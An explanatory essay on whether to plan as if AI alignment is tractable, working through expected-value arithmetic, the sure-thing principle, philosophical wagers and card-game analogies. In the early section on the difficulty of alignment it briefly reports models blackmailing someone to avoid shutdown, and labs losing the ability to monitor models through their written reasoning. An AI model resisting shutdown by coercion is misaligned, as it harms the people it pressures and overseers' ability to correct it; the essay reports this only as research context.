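# Acting as if AI alignment is tractable: when it agrees with expected value and when it does not

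## What does it mean to act as if alignment is tractable?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend, including when the system is more capable than people. Nobody yet knows how hard the problem is. Acting as if alignment is tractable means choosing between plans on the assumption that the problem can be solved, even if one thinks failure much more likely than success. Many people who doubt that anyone will solve it in time still plan this way. They reason that if a solution is impossible, their efforts will fail whatever they do, so they may as well plan for the case in which effort can help.

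### Why the difficulty is still unknown

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes alignment as getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He sees generalisation as the main obstacle. Developers can't be sure that the values they train into a system will carry over to the situations where it is used, which resemble the training less and less as the system grows more capable. Rewarding good behaviour during training, a common method, works well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. Developers also try to steer a model towards the well-behaved part of the human writing it learned from, but further training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its principles to reach them. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and will probably not get one soon without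 help from more powerful AI. For now, they have to find out by experiment how much work alignment needs.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger describes how hard alignment might be, using a scale from Chris Olah, his colleague at the AI company Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial, through as hard as the steam engine and then the Apollo moon programme, to as hard as P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. But people can still read what these models do and catch the faults, and he expects the hard part to begin when they no longer can. He therefore finds little evidence against the Apollo level, though he is somewhat sceptical of the P-versus-NP level.

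Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), looks at the same company's models and is more hopeful. He reports that fairly simple additions to the training data reduced "agentic misalignment", misbehaviour such as blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown, to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But he too calls the work so far "easy mode", because people could still understand the models' outputs, and he considers the alignment of superhuman systems an unsolved problem. The two researchers largely agree about the evidence but disagree about how far today's success will extend. The easy period may already be ending, since Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI was progressively losing its ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much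 longer.

For planning, it is enough to sort possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might turn out, into two groups. In tractable worlds, a feasible amount of technical work makes very capable AI safe in time; in hard worlds, no feasible amount does. The line between them is not at a fixed point on Olah's scale, because it depends on how much time is left. A problem of Apollo size might be tractable with fifteen years to go and hard with two. Hard worlds are not lost by definition, since people might never build the AI that they cannot make safe.

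### Credence and expected value

Someone who does not know which kind of world they live in can still judge how likely each kind is. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a person who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. They should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

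Specialists' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction differ widely. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate in January 2026 from 40–50% to 5–8%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives more estimates. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

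Most of these figures depend on what people will do as well as on how hard alignment is, so they should not be read as credences in hard worlds. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI whom Transformer cites, thinks safe AI is possible but companies will not produce it without regulation. Anyone who agrees with him can have a high credence in tractable worlds and still expect a disaster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, likewise thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Dalrymple's estimate is closer to a judgement about difficulty, since he assumes no further progress on alignment. He seems to think the existing work is nearly enough.

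A credence does not tell anyone what to do until they combine it with payoffs. The expected value of an action is the average of its payoffs across all worlds, each weighted by its credence. A bet from Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, shows how this works with just two worlds, one in which it rains tomorrow and one in which it stays dry. The bettor wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. For someone whose credence in rain is 0.8, the expected value of the bet is

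0.2 × $15 − 0.8 × $10 = −$5.

Declining is worth $0 whether or not it rains, so a person who maximises expected value declines. They would be indifferent if their credence in rain were 0.6, and should take the bet if it were lower.

### Believing, assuming and calculating

The phrase "acting as if alignment is tractable" can cover a belief, a working assumption or a calculation, and people often run these together.

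Believing that alignment is tractable means taking it to be true. Beliefs respond to evidence, and nobody can adopt one at will because it would be convenient. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that alignment is tractable does not believe that it is, and the usefulness of believing it would not be evidence that it is true.

A working assumption is a claim that someone uses as a premise in planning without believing it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished it from belief in his 1992 book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, whose central definitions Alston quotes in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that a claim is true, while acceptance is a policy of reasoning from the claim in a given setting when deciding what to think or do. A person can have that policy without feeling that the claim is true. Cohen's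 standard example is a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that a client is not guilty but does not believe it. Soter points out in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that the lawyer can accept the client's innocence in the courtroom and drop the assumption at brunch with friends, and that accepting it implies no particular confidence that it is true.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim for one decision and unreasonable to accept it for another. One of his examples, which Lennertz retells, is a person planning a construction project whose subcontractors have each quoted a range of prices. The planner accepts that every cost will come in at the top of its range, without believing it, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. On this account,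 a researcher might reasonably assume that alignment is tractable when choosing which experiment to run, and set the assumption aside when advising a government on whether to permit a larger model. However, the planner's assumption is pessimistic and guards against the worse mistake. The assumption that alignment is tractable is optimistic, so it needs some other defence.

In a passage that Lennertz quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker observes that accepting a false claim can greatly simplify an inquiry when the inquirer knows that the error will not significantly affect the answer. For example, people use Newton's laws to predict where a projectile will land after a short flight, although relativity is more accurate, because the landing point comes out practically the same. With alignment, the answer is a choice of plan. By Stalnaker's standard, then, assuming that alignment is tractable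 is harmless if the same plan looks best whether or not the hard worlds are considered.

Conditional expected value is expected value calculated over only the worlds that a plan keeps, with their credences scaled up to add to 1. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.1 to worlds where alignment is as hard as building the steam engine, 0.2 to worlds where it is as hard as the Apollo program but still feasible in time, and 0.7 to hard worlds. If they leave out the hard worlds, the other two credences become one third and two thirds. They can do this calculation without believing or assuming that alignment is tractable. A planner who does assume it and reasons consistently will pick the action with the highest conditional expected value, but may forget the 0.7 credence in hard worlds.

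The rain bet is worth $15 if the weather is dry, so a bettor who plans only for dry weather will take it. But its expected value over both wet and dry weather is −$5. The bettor may correctly believe that it will probably rain. Their mistake is to leave out the case in which the bet loses money.

### The argument for planning on tractable worlds

Supporters of the policy therefore need a reason to think that alignment is unlike the rain bet. The usual argument runs as follows.

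1. If alignment is hard, humanity loses whatever anyone does.
2. So everything that a choice can affect lies in the tractable worlds.
3. So the best choice is whatever does best in the tractable worlds.

Suppose a funder can pay for either alignment research or a campaign for a treaty to delay very capable AI. The funder scores outcomes from 0 (everything lost) to 100, and has a credence of 0.3 in tractable worlds and 0.7 in hard ones. In tractable worlds, research scores 60 and the campaign 50. In hard worlds, if premise 1 is true, both score 0. Research then has the higher expected value (0.3 × 60 = 18, against 0.3 × 50 = 15) and the higher expected value conditional on tractability (60 against 50). It would still have the higher expected value if the funder's credence in tractable worlds were only 0.01 (0.6 against 0.5). The argument appeals to pessimists in large part because it works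 at any credence above zero, so they can accept it without becoming more hopeful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who considers survival very unlikely, stated the argument in order to reject it. Part of his April 2022 post answers an imagined questioner. In the second question, the questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, despite arguments that it is almost certainly doomed, because if those arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway (premise 1). When Yudkowsky says no, the questioner replies that all of humanity's expected utility lies in the worlds where the scheme turns out to be feasible (step 2). Expected utility is expected value with payoffs that stand for how good each outcome is. Jeffrey Ladish's response to the post, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), which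 takes its slogan from card games, also warned against staking everything on one unlikely scheme.

The questioner's version makes a stronger claim than the three numbered steps, because it says survival depends on one person's idea. That idea could fail even in a world where alignment is tractable and someone else's idea succeeds. The general version avoids this problem by setting aside only the worlds where no feasible technical work is enough.

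Even so, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1. Step 2 restates it in terms of choices, and step 3 follows for anyone who maximises expected value, because adding the same amount to every option's score leaves their order unchanged. But premise 1 does not follow from the definition of a hard world, which is only that technical work cannot make very capable AI safe in time. Concluding that "humanity loses whatever anyone does" also requires assuming that people will build the AI regardless and that no decision made beforehand will change how badly things go. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until labs have shared safety standards, and wants governments to coordinate on how AI develops. If such measures could stop people from building a system they cannot make safe, choices would matter in hard worlds too.

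Even a small benefit in hard worlds can change which project has the higher expected value. Suppose the funder decides that the treaty campaign scores 5 in hard worlds, where research still scores 0. The campaign's expected value rises to 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 18.5, which is more than the 18 for research. The conditional expected values are still 60 for research and 50 for the campaign, so the two calculations now favour different projects. If the campaign scored 4 in hard worlds, its expected value would be 17.8 and research would stay just ahead. A single action that helps in hard worlds is enough to make premise 1 false, but whether the funder should switch projects depends on how much each project helps or harms in those worlds and on how likely the funder thinks those worlds are.

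## When can the worlds where effort fails be left out of the calculation?

In the funder's choice between alignment research and a treaty campaign, a benefit of 5 from the campaign in hard worlds reversed the decision, but a benefit of 4 did not. A little algebra gives the exact threshold for this choice and for any other choice between two actions.

### The break-even loss

Call the actions A and B, and let p be the planner's credence in the worlds that the plan keeps. That leaves 1 − p for the excluded worlds. D_T is the payoff of A minus the payoff of B in the kept worlds, and D_H is the same difference in the excluded worlds. (The letters stand for tractable and hard, but the algebra works for any division.) A's expected value then exceeds B's by

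p × D_T + (1 − p) × D_H.

A planner who leaves out the excluded worlds looks only at D_T, and chooses A if it is positive. If D_H is 0, the second term disappears and the full calculation always gives the same ranking, however small p is. If D_H is positive, A is better in both kinds of world and the planner is safe again. The two methods can disagree only when the action that does better in the kept worlds does worse in the excluded ones. Even then, A has the higher expected value as long as

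D_H > −[p / (1 − p)] × D_T.

The amount on the right, without its minus sign, is the break-even loss, which is the largest loss in the excluded worlds that A's gain in the kept worlds can offset. With p = 0.2 and D_T = 10, the break-even loss is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If A does 2 worse than B in the excluded worlds, A is still ahead overall by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. If A does 3 worse, it is behind by 0.4. In the funder's case, p was 0.3 and the break-even loss was about 4.3, which is why a loss of 4 did not change the choice but a loss of 5 reversed it.

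The break-even loss shrinks quickly as the planner becomes more pessimistic:

| Credence in the kept worlds | Break-even loss for a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 |

This is awkward for the policy of planning on tractable worlds, because the policy is meant for pessimists. Someone who gives tractable worlds a credence of 0.9 can ignore large side effects in hard worlds and still choose correctly, but someone whose credence is 0.01 can ignore them only if they are at most a hundredth of the gain. A pessimist therefore has to know how small D_H is, unless it is exactly 0.

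The same inequality gives the credence a plan needs. If A gains 10 in the kept worlds and loses 5 in the excluded ones, it has the higher expected value only when p is above 5 / (10 + 5), or one third. A planner who cannot settle on an exact credence may still be sure that it is above or below one third.

D_H is an average over many different hard worlds. Suppose these worlds are equally likely, and a plan makes no difference in 49 out of every 50 but does 200 worse than its rival in the other one. The average loss is 4. If p = 0.2 and the plan gains 10 in the kept worlds, the expected loss from the hard worlds (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) exceeds the expected gain from the kept worlds (0.2 × 10 = 2). Someone who pictured a typical hard world would see no loss.

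### Terrible worlds that make no difference

The condition doesn't depend on how bad the excluded worlds are. Suppose the funder decides that hard worlds are worth −1,000, whichever project gets the money. Research then has an expected value of 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −682, and the campaign has 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −685. Research is still ahead by 3, as it was when hard worlds were worth 0. A hard world drops out of the comparison if it is equally bad under every action, however bad that is, but even a fairly mild one stays in if one action makes it better than another does.

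Hard worlds that score 0 can still affect the verdict, because the zero point of a utility scale is only a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that utilities measure options only relative to one another. In its example, a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, with Bangkok three quarters of the way up. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can then be scored 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. Moving the zero doesn't change D_T or D_H, and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor, so neither can change the verdict. But the planner has to use one scale throughout, so a year of life lost in a hard world counts as much as one lost in a tractable world unless there is a reason to discount it.

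### Comparing more than two plans

With several options, the plan that does best in the kept worlds has to pass the test against each of its rivals. It is not enough to check the runner-up. In this example, the credence in tractable worlds is 0.2:

| Plan | Payoff in tractable worlds | Payoff in hard worlds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 12.0 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 11.6 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 12.8 |

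Plan A's lead of 10 over B in tractable worlds would offset a deficit of up to 2.5 in hard ones, and the actual deficit is only 2. A's lead of 20 over C would offset a deficit of up to 5, but the actual deficit is 6. C therefore has the highest expected value, although it comes last in tractable worlds. Someone who drew up a shortlist by assuming tractability might drop C before anyone had considered hard worlds.

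### Is the project worth starting?

Effort has a cost, and people usually pay it whether or not the effort succeeds. Suppose a project costs 3 units, meaning that the same money and labour would have done 3 units of good elsewhere. It brings a benefit of 10 in tractable worlds and nothing in hard ones. Compared with not starting, its D_T is 10 − 3 = 7 and its D_H is −3. A planner who assumes tractability sees a gain of 7 and goes ahead. With a credence of 0.2 in tractable worlds, however, the expected value is

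0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.

The break-even loss is only 1.75, and the project loses 3. It would be worth starting only if the credence were above 0.3.

Suppose a second project also costs 3 but brings a benefit of only 8 in tractable worlds. The first project is then better by 2 in tractable worlds, and the two are equal in hard ones because both cost 3. Assuming tractability therefore ranks the projects correctly, but it also makes both look worth starting (+7 and +5) when their expected values are negative (−1 and −1.4).

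A researcher with a year's salary already committed can therefore safely assume that alignment is tractable when choosing between two experiments of the same length, but not when deciding whether to enter the field. A foundation also can't safely assume it when deciding how much of its budget to give the field. This fits Bratman's view that it can be reasonable to accept a claim for one decision and not for another.

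When costs differ, a planner who assumes tractability can even rank the projects wrongly. If the second project instead costs 1 and brings a benefit of 7 in tractable worlds, its net payoff there is 6, so the planner prefers the more expensive project, whose net payoff there is 7. Over all the worlds, the cheaper project is worth 0.2 × 7 − 1 = 0.4 and the more expensive one is worth −1.

Spending money on alignment can still have a cost in hard worlds, even if everyone is going to die. A grant could instead relieve suffering this year even if the world ends in ten, and the cost has to include whatever it would have achieved in that time. The cost would be zero if the money could do no other good before the loss and could not help to prevent it.

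### Assuming tractability and assuming survival

Humanity's survival depends partly on which plan people choose, but the difficulty of alignment does not. Decision theorists would call the difficulty a state of the world and survival an outcome. Assuming that humanity survives is easy to confuse with assuming that alignment is tractable, because the arguments for the two sound just alike. The argument for assuming survival is that if humanity dies out, no plan will have been any use, so people should plan for the case in which it survives.

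Suppose a reckless plan gives humanity a 10% chance of survival and a careful plan gives it a 60% chance. If humanity survives, the future is worth 100 under the reckless plan and 80 under the careful one. Extinction is worth 0. Someone who assumes survival picks the reckless plan, but the careful plan has the higher expected value, 0.6 × 80 = 48 compared with 0.1 × 100 = 10.

The decomposition used the same p for both actions. Here the credence in the kept worlds is 0.1 under the reckless plan and 0.6 under the other, and assuming survival removes that difference from the calculation. The reckless plan's expected value is 38 lower. Its better future adds 0.1 × 20 = 2, but its lower chance of reaching any future subtracts 0.5 × 80 = 40. A planner who assumes survival counts the gain from the better future but leaves out the loss of 40.

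Assuming tractability does not have this effect, because failure remains possible in a tractable world and the careful plan still gets credit for making it less likely. Suppose the credence in tractable worlds is 0.8 and neither plan saves anyone in hard worlds. In tractable worlds, humanity survives 75% of the time with the careful plan and 12.5% of the time with the reckless one, which gives the same overall chances as before. The expected values conditional on tractability are 60 for the careful plan and 12.5 for the reckless one.

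The boundary between tractable and hard worlds needs some care for the same reason, since it depends on how much time is left, which people can change. If a treaty delays very capable AI by ten years, a problem that was out of reach may become solvable. If a planner then moves that world from the hard group to the tractable one, the action has changed p, and the simple formula no longer holds. The planner can avoid this by sorting worlds by facts that the choice doesn't affect, such as how much work the problem requires and how much time there would be without the treaty. The calculation can then count the treaty's benefit as a better payoff in some of the hard worlds.

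### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this kind of reasoning its classic form in 1954. He imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes the outcome of the next presidential election matters to the decision. The businessman works out that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.

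The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* states the principle with the proviso that the person has no influence on whether the event occurs. The businessman's purchase will not swing a presidential election, but the choice between the reckless plan and the careful one does affect whether humanity survives. Without the proviso, the principle would favour the reckless plan, because it seems at least as good either way. It scores 100 against the careful plan's 80 if humanity survives, and both score 0 if humanity does not.

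The principle is therefore not a law of logic. *The Sure Thing* (2021) links its failures to questions about causality and to Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better than another within every group but worse when the groups are combined. In the usual medical example, one treatment does better among both mild and severe cases but worse overall, because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Similarly, the reckless plan looks good because the comparison ignores how much more often the plan leads to extinction.

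Savage's formal axiom applies even more directly to excluded worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), someone comparing two acts should ignore the states in which both acts have the same consequences. This condition is stricter than D_H = 0, because it requires the same result in each excluded world, whereas D_H can also be 0 when gains in some worlds offset losses in others. For someone maximising expected value, an average of 0 is enough to leave those worlds out.

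Many people do not choose as the axiom requires. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation in 1953, using two choices between lotteries. His lotteries are easiest to follow as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
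| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In each choice, the last column is the same for both options. Anyone who ignores that column faces the same decision twice and should choose the same way both times. But many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found this pattern in 17 of 29 subjects.

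For people with such preferences, the level of the shared outcome matters. They are reluctant to gamble when they would otherwise be certain of a million dollars, and more willing when they will probably get nothing anyway. Someone who feels the same way about alignment can't leave out hard worlds merely because every plan does equally badly there. A risky research project may look more attractive to them when they are likely to lose everything than it would if success were assured. Expected utility still has wide support as a standard for how people ought to choose, and by that standard the last column is irrelevant. But the claim that only differences count comes from that standard, so a planner who rejects the standard needs another reason to set hard worlds aside.

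### Setting aside theories on which nothing matters

An older argument in moral philosophy has the same structure. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Jacob Ross (2006) considered theories on which ethical choices matter less than people suppose, or do not matter at all. The simplest such theory is that all options are equally good. It gives no reason to choose one option over another, so a person who gives it some credence must get any reasons for choosing from the other theories they take seriously. Even someone who is 99.9% sure that all options are equal should act on the theories that make up the remaining 0.1%. D_H is 0 in this case because all options have equal value under the theory, so no further facts about the options could change it.

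Other theories only lower the stakes. For these, Ross weighs each theory's probability against its "disparity", the gap between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. With two options, the disparity is the size of the payoff difference, and multiplying it by the theory's probability amounts to the break-even test. Suppose A is better by 50 under a theory with a credence of 0.1, and B is better by 2 under a rival theory with a credence of 0.9. A is the better choice, because 0.1 × 50 = 5 is more than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If B were better by 6 under the rival theory, B would be the better choice, because 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is more than 5.

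The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ross in discussing the danger that tiny credences in very high-stakes theories will dominate a person's decisions. This danger does not arise if D_H is really 0, because then nothing weighs against the small credence. It returns if effort requires any sacrifice. With a credence of 0.001 in tractable worlds and a sacrifice of 3, a project needs a benefit of more than 3,000 in those worlds to be worthwhile, and a planner may be tempted to assume a benefit that large. Some philosophers prefer to ignore very small probabilities, but the encyclopedia also reports the objection that small probabilities add up over many decisions.

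Ross extended his argument to nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what is good or right. He imagined having to send a runaway trolley left or right. One moral theory favours left and nihilism gives no reason to go right, so the only reason is for going left. This step is less secure, because if nihilism is true there are no values to subtract. On a theory where all options are equally good, the difference between them is 0, but under nihilism the difference is undefined, and so is any average that includes it.

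Treating a missing comparison as a tie can also produce absurd results. Suppose one theory ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A, and each theory cannot compare the remaining option with the two it ranks. If every missing comparison counts as a tie, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no best choice.

A planner who doesn't know whether research or a treaty campaign would do better in hard worlds may enter 0 for the difference in an expected-value calculation. That is correct only if the possible gains and losses, weighted by probability, cancel out, and not having thought about hard worlds is no evidence that this is so.

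### Carlsmith's objection to wagering on realism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued against a wager of this kind in *Against the normative realist's wager* (2022). Normative realism here is the view that there are facts about what matters that don't depend on anyone's mind or reduce to facts about the natural world. Some philosophers find this view improbable but act as if it were true, because they think all or nearly all of what matters lies in the worlds where it is true.

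Carlsmith tests the wager by imagining that Martha, an angel who knows whether realism is true, offers you a deal. If realism is true, you get $100. If it is false, she burns you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. With a credence of 1% in realism, the $100 is worth one dollar in expectation, and there is a 99% chance of more than a hundred deaths. Carlsmith would refuse, but someone who leaves out the worlds where realism is false should accept. By the break-even formula, the deal is worth taking only if the burning counts as a loss of less than about $1.01.

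The wagerer's defence is that nothing matters if realism is false, so the burning is no loss. One of Carlsmith's two replies is that it is overconfident to give zero credence to the view that things matter even in a purely natural world. Even at a credence of 0.1%, the deal trades more than 0.1 expected deaths that matter for an expected gain of one dollar.

Carlsmith tests how confident people really are by having Martha offer them two buttons. The red one saves one life if realism is true, and the blue one saves N lives if it is false. Suppose someone has 10% credence in realism, 1% in things mattering without it and 89% in nihilism. If lives count only where things matter, this person should be indifferent when N is 10, because each button then saves an expected 0.1 lives that matter. If N is 9, they should press the red button, which means preferring a 10% chance of saving one life to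 a 90% chance of saving nine. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if it offered only a 50% chance of saving one life. He recommends that people compare the N their stated credences imply with the N they would actually accept.

Carlsmith's other reply is that people would still care about being burned alive even if nihilism were true. Nihilism does not require indifference, because if it is true, nothing is required. He pictures a court that hears a representative from each possible world. The representative from the nihilist world has nothing to say when the judge asks whether the deal *should* go ahead, because nobody there recognises any shoulds, but objects strongly when the judge asks whether anyone *wants* to stop it. The verdict therefore depends on which question the judge allows. A commenter on the essay answered that there is a principled reason to leave the nihilist out,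 which is that the nihilist's world is the only one where no reasons count for or against an action.

In a footnote, Carlsmith considers a theory on which there are facts about what matters and they require people to be indifferent to everything. This is close to Ross's simplest case, where the difference is 0. Carlsmith still hesitates to take Martha's deal when the burning happens only if that theory is true, and he looks for reasons to refuse it. If none of them works, he thinks accepting it would be less bad than accepting the deals that depend on nihilism or on realism being false. His main objection is to the claim that the excluded worlds are neutral.

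Carlsmith also warns against letting the wager change what one believes. A person who fully assumed realism would expect to win Martha's $100, even after watching a friend take the same deal and burn. One of Carlsmith's friends wondered whether to believe less in evolution because it makes realism harder to defend. Wagerers do not need to change their beliefs in this way. In another example, Bob is 99% sure that he is about to die of poison, but acts as if he will live because his actions matter much only if he does. If he lives, he may deserve credit for his reasoning about what to do, but not for predicting that he would live. Likewise, if alignment turns out to be easy, that will not show that the people who planned on its being easy had forecast it well.

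Alignment planners usually exclude hard worlds because they think no available action would change how much suffering or death happens there, not because they think it would be unimportant. That is a claim about causes, so Carlsmith's discussion of nihilism does not address it, but Martha's test still applies. If a planner with a credence of 0.1 in tractable worlds refuses a plan that gains 10 there and does 2 worse than its rival in hard worlds, the planner is already giving weight to hard worlds. Someone who says that no plan could do 2 worse in hard worlds is making a prediction about particular plans, and it can be right about one plan and wrong about another. For example, a plan might shorten the time before a disaster or use up money that could have delayed one.

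## When does "play to your outs" work in games?

A losing card player often does best to assume that the right card is coming. Players call this playing to your outs, where an out is a card or event that would still let the losing side win. In 2022 Jeffrey Ladish proposed it as a motto for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He writes in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that the idea came from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. Rose had mentioned its use in Magic: The Gathering, a game in which two players fight with creatures and spells drawn from shuffled decks.

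Ladish wanted to replace Yudkowsky's slogan, "dying with dignity", with "play to your outs". Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean raising the log-odds of humanity's survival, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of survival and the chance of extinction. Ladish thought the two slogans described the same strategy, but he found Yudkowsky's demotivating because it made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. A good Magic player who is far behind knows that most ways the game could continue end in a loss, and keeps looking for one that wins.

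Ladish warned against planning around what Yudkowsky called "comfortable improbabilities". The real world has no deck that is sure to contain the right card, so playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Ladish's examples are searching for alignment methods that might work, for exceptionally talented researchers, and for policies that would allow more time and reduce racing between developers. He expects any workable plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it reasonable to work on one of them while doubting that the others will go right.

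These outs include some that don't depend on alignment being tractable. For example, a policy that keeps people from building an AI they cannot make safe would work in a world where alignment is hard. Someone who follows Ladish's advice therefore has to look for outs in hard worlds before excluding those worlds from their plans.

### Why it costs nothing in Magic

The game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast (2015), illustrates the advice with a professional match between Craig Jones and Olivier Ruel. Jones was losing when he drew Char, a spell that deals damage. Using it to destroy Ruel's best creature was the obvious play but would only have delayed defeat by a few turns, so Jones aimed it at Ruel instead. This would win the match only if he then drew another damage spell. He drew Lightning Helix, which dealt the last three points of damage.

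The same article gives a simpler example. A player will lose unless the next card is End Hostilities, which clears the board of creatures. The player can either make the usual sensible moves or play as if the card will certainly come, by keeping a creature in hand and sacrificing another to block an attack.

| | End Hostilities does not come | End Hostilities comes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual moves | Loses | Will probably lose |
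| Moves that assume the card | Loses | Will probably win |

Both ways of playing have the same payoff in the excluded cases (the first column), so the player can ignore them. As Wizards of the Coast points out, it makes no difference whether the deck holds four copies of the card or one. Suppose the card has a 1 in 40 chance of coming, and playing as if it will come raises the chance of winning in that case from 30% to 70%. The player's overall chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and the player loses nothing when the card doesn't come.

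The first column is the same because a narrow defeat and a crushing one both count as one loss. Even Magic has small exceptions. According to the article, a player may concede a hopeless game to save time, or hide cards from an opponent they will face again. These benefits are worth having exactly when the out does not come.

All wins also count the same. One commenter on Ladish's post observed that in many games any win is better than any non-win, but that this may not be true in life. A lot of pain might be worth it to raise humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points, but not by 0.02 points. A Magic player doesn't have to weigh this, because what they sacrifice has no value after the game.

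### Bridge, where some losses cost more

In contract bridge, two pairs of players compete to win 13 tricks. One pair contracts to take a certain number, and one of its members, the declarer, plays both of that pair's hands without seeing the defenders' cards. Bridge teachers recommend much the same reasoning as in Magic. In *Bridge by Frank Stewart*, Stewart (2015) calls it "thoughtful wishing" and advises a declarer who can make the contract only if the defenders' cards are distributed a certain way to assume that they are.

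Robson (1996), in *Wishful thinking*, applies this to a contract of four spades, which requires ten tricks with spades as trumps. Players value an ace at 4 points, a king at 3 and a queen at 2, and East's opening bid had shown a hand worth 12 to 14. East then played the ace, king and queen of one suit, for 9 points. The declarer could succeed only if East also held one particular missing ace, which would bring the total to 13. The queen of trumps would then give East 15 points, too many for the opening bid. The declarer should therefore play as if West holds that queen, even though East at first seems more likely to have it.

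If the assumption is false, the declarer may fail by two tricks instead of one, which Robson calls "a small price to pay". The scoring on that deal supports him, since success earned 620 points, failing by one trick lost 100 and failing by two lost 200. Acting on the assumption therefore gains 720 points when it is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, so it raises the expected score if the chance that it is right is above 100 / 820, or about 12%.

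The loss can be much larger. Suppose a declarer in four hearts can choose between two lines of play. Line A makes the contract 20% of the time and otherwise fails by three tricks. Line B always fails by one. A declarer who assumes that the cards lie favourably will always choose A, but whether A has the higher expected score depends on how many points each result is worth.

The World Bridge Federation sets the points in Law 77 of *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017*. In hearts, each trick above the sixth is worth 30, so four of them make 120, and a bonus of 300 brings the total to 420. The pair loses 50 for each missing trick. These scores are for a pair that is not vulnerable. Vulnerability is a status fixed before the deal that raises both bonuses and penalties. Defenders who expect a contract to fail can also double it, which increases the points at stake. A vulnerable pair that makes the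 doubled contract scores 240 for the four tricks, 500 for the contract and 50 for making it doubled, a total of 790. If the contract fails, the pair loses 200 for the first missing trick and 300 for each of the next two.

| Conditions | Contract made | Fails by one | Fails by three | A's expected score | B's score | Chance A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable, undoubled | 420 | −50 | −150 | −36 | −50 | 17.5% |
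| Vulnerable, undoubled | 620 | −100 | −300 | −116 | −100 | 21.7% |
| Not vulnerable, doubled | 590 | −100 | −500 | −282 | −100 | 36.7% |
| Vulnerable, doubled | 790 | −200 | −800 | −482 | −200 | 37.7% |

A is better than B by 14 points when the pair is not vulnerable and the contract is undoubled, but worse by 282 when the pair is vulnerable and the contract is doubled, even though the cards and the chance of success are the same. Vulnerability alone reverses the choice, though only narrowly. From the first row to the last, A's gain over B when it succeeds rises from 470 to 990, but its loss when it fails rises from 100 to 600.

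Sometimes the useful assumption is a pessimistic one. Stewart adds that a declarer whose contract is in danger only if the cards lie badly should assume that they do and take precautions. Wizards of the Coast likewise tells a Magic player who is winning to pretend that the opponent is about to draw End Hostilities, and to keep some creatures in hand. Both players assume the situation in which their choice matters, which is a lucky draw for someone far behind and an unlucky one for someone far ahead. Like a gamble, a precaution is a mistake if it gives up too much in the ordinary cases.

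### When to pull the goalie

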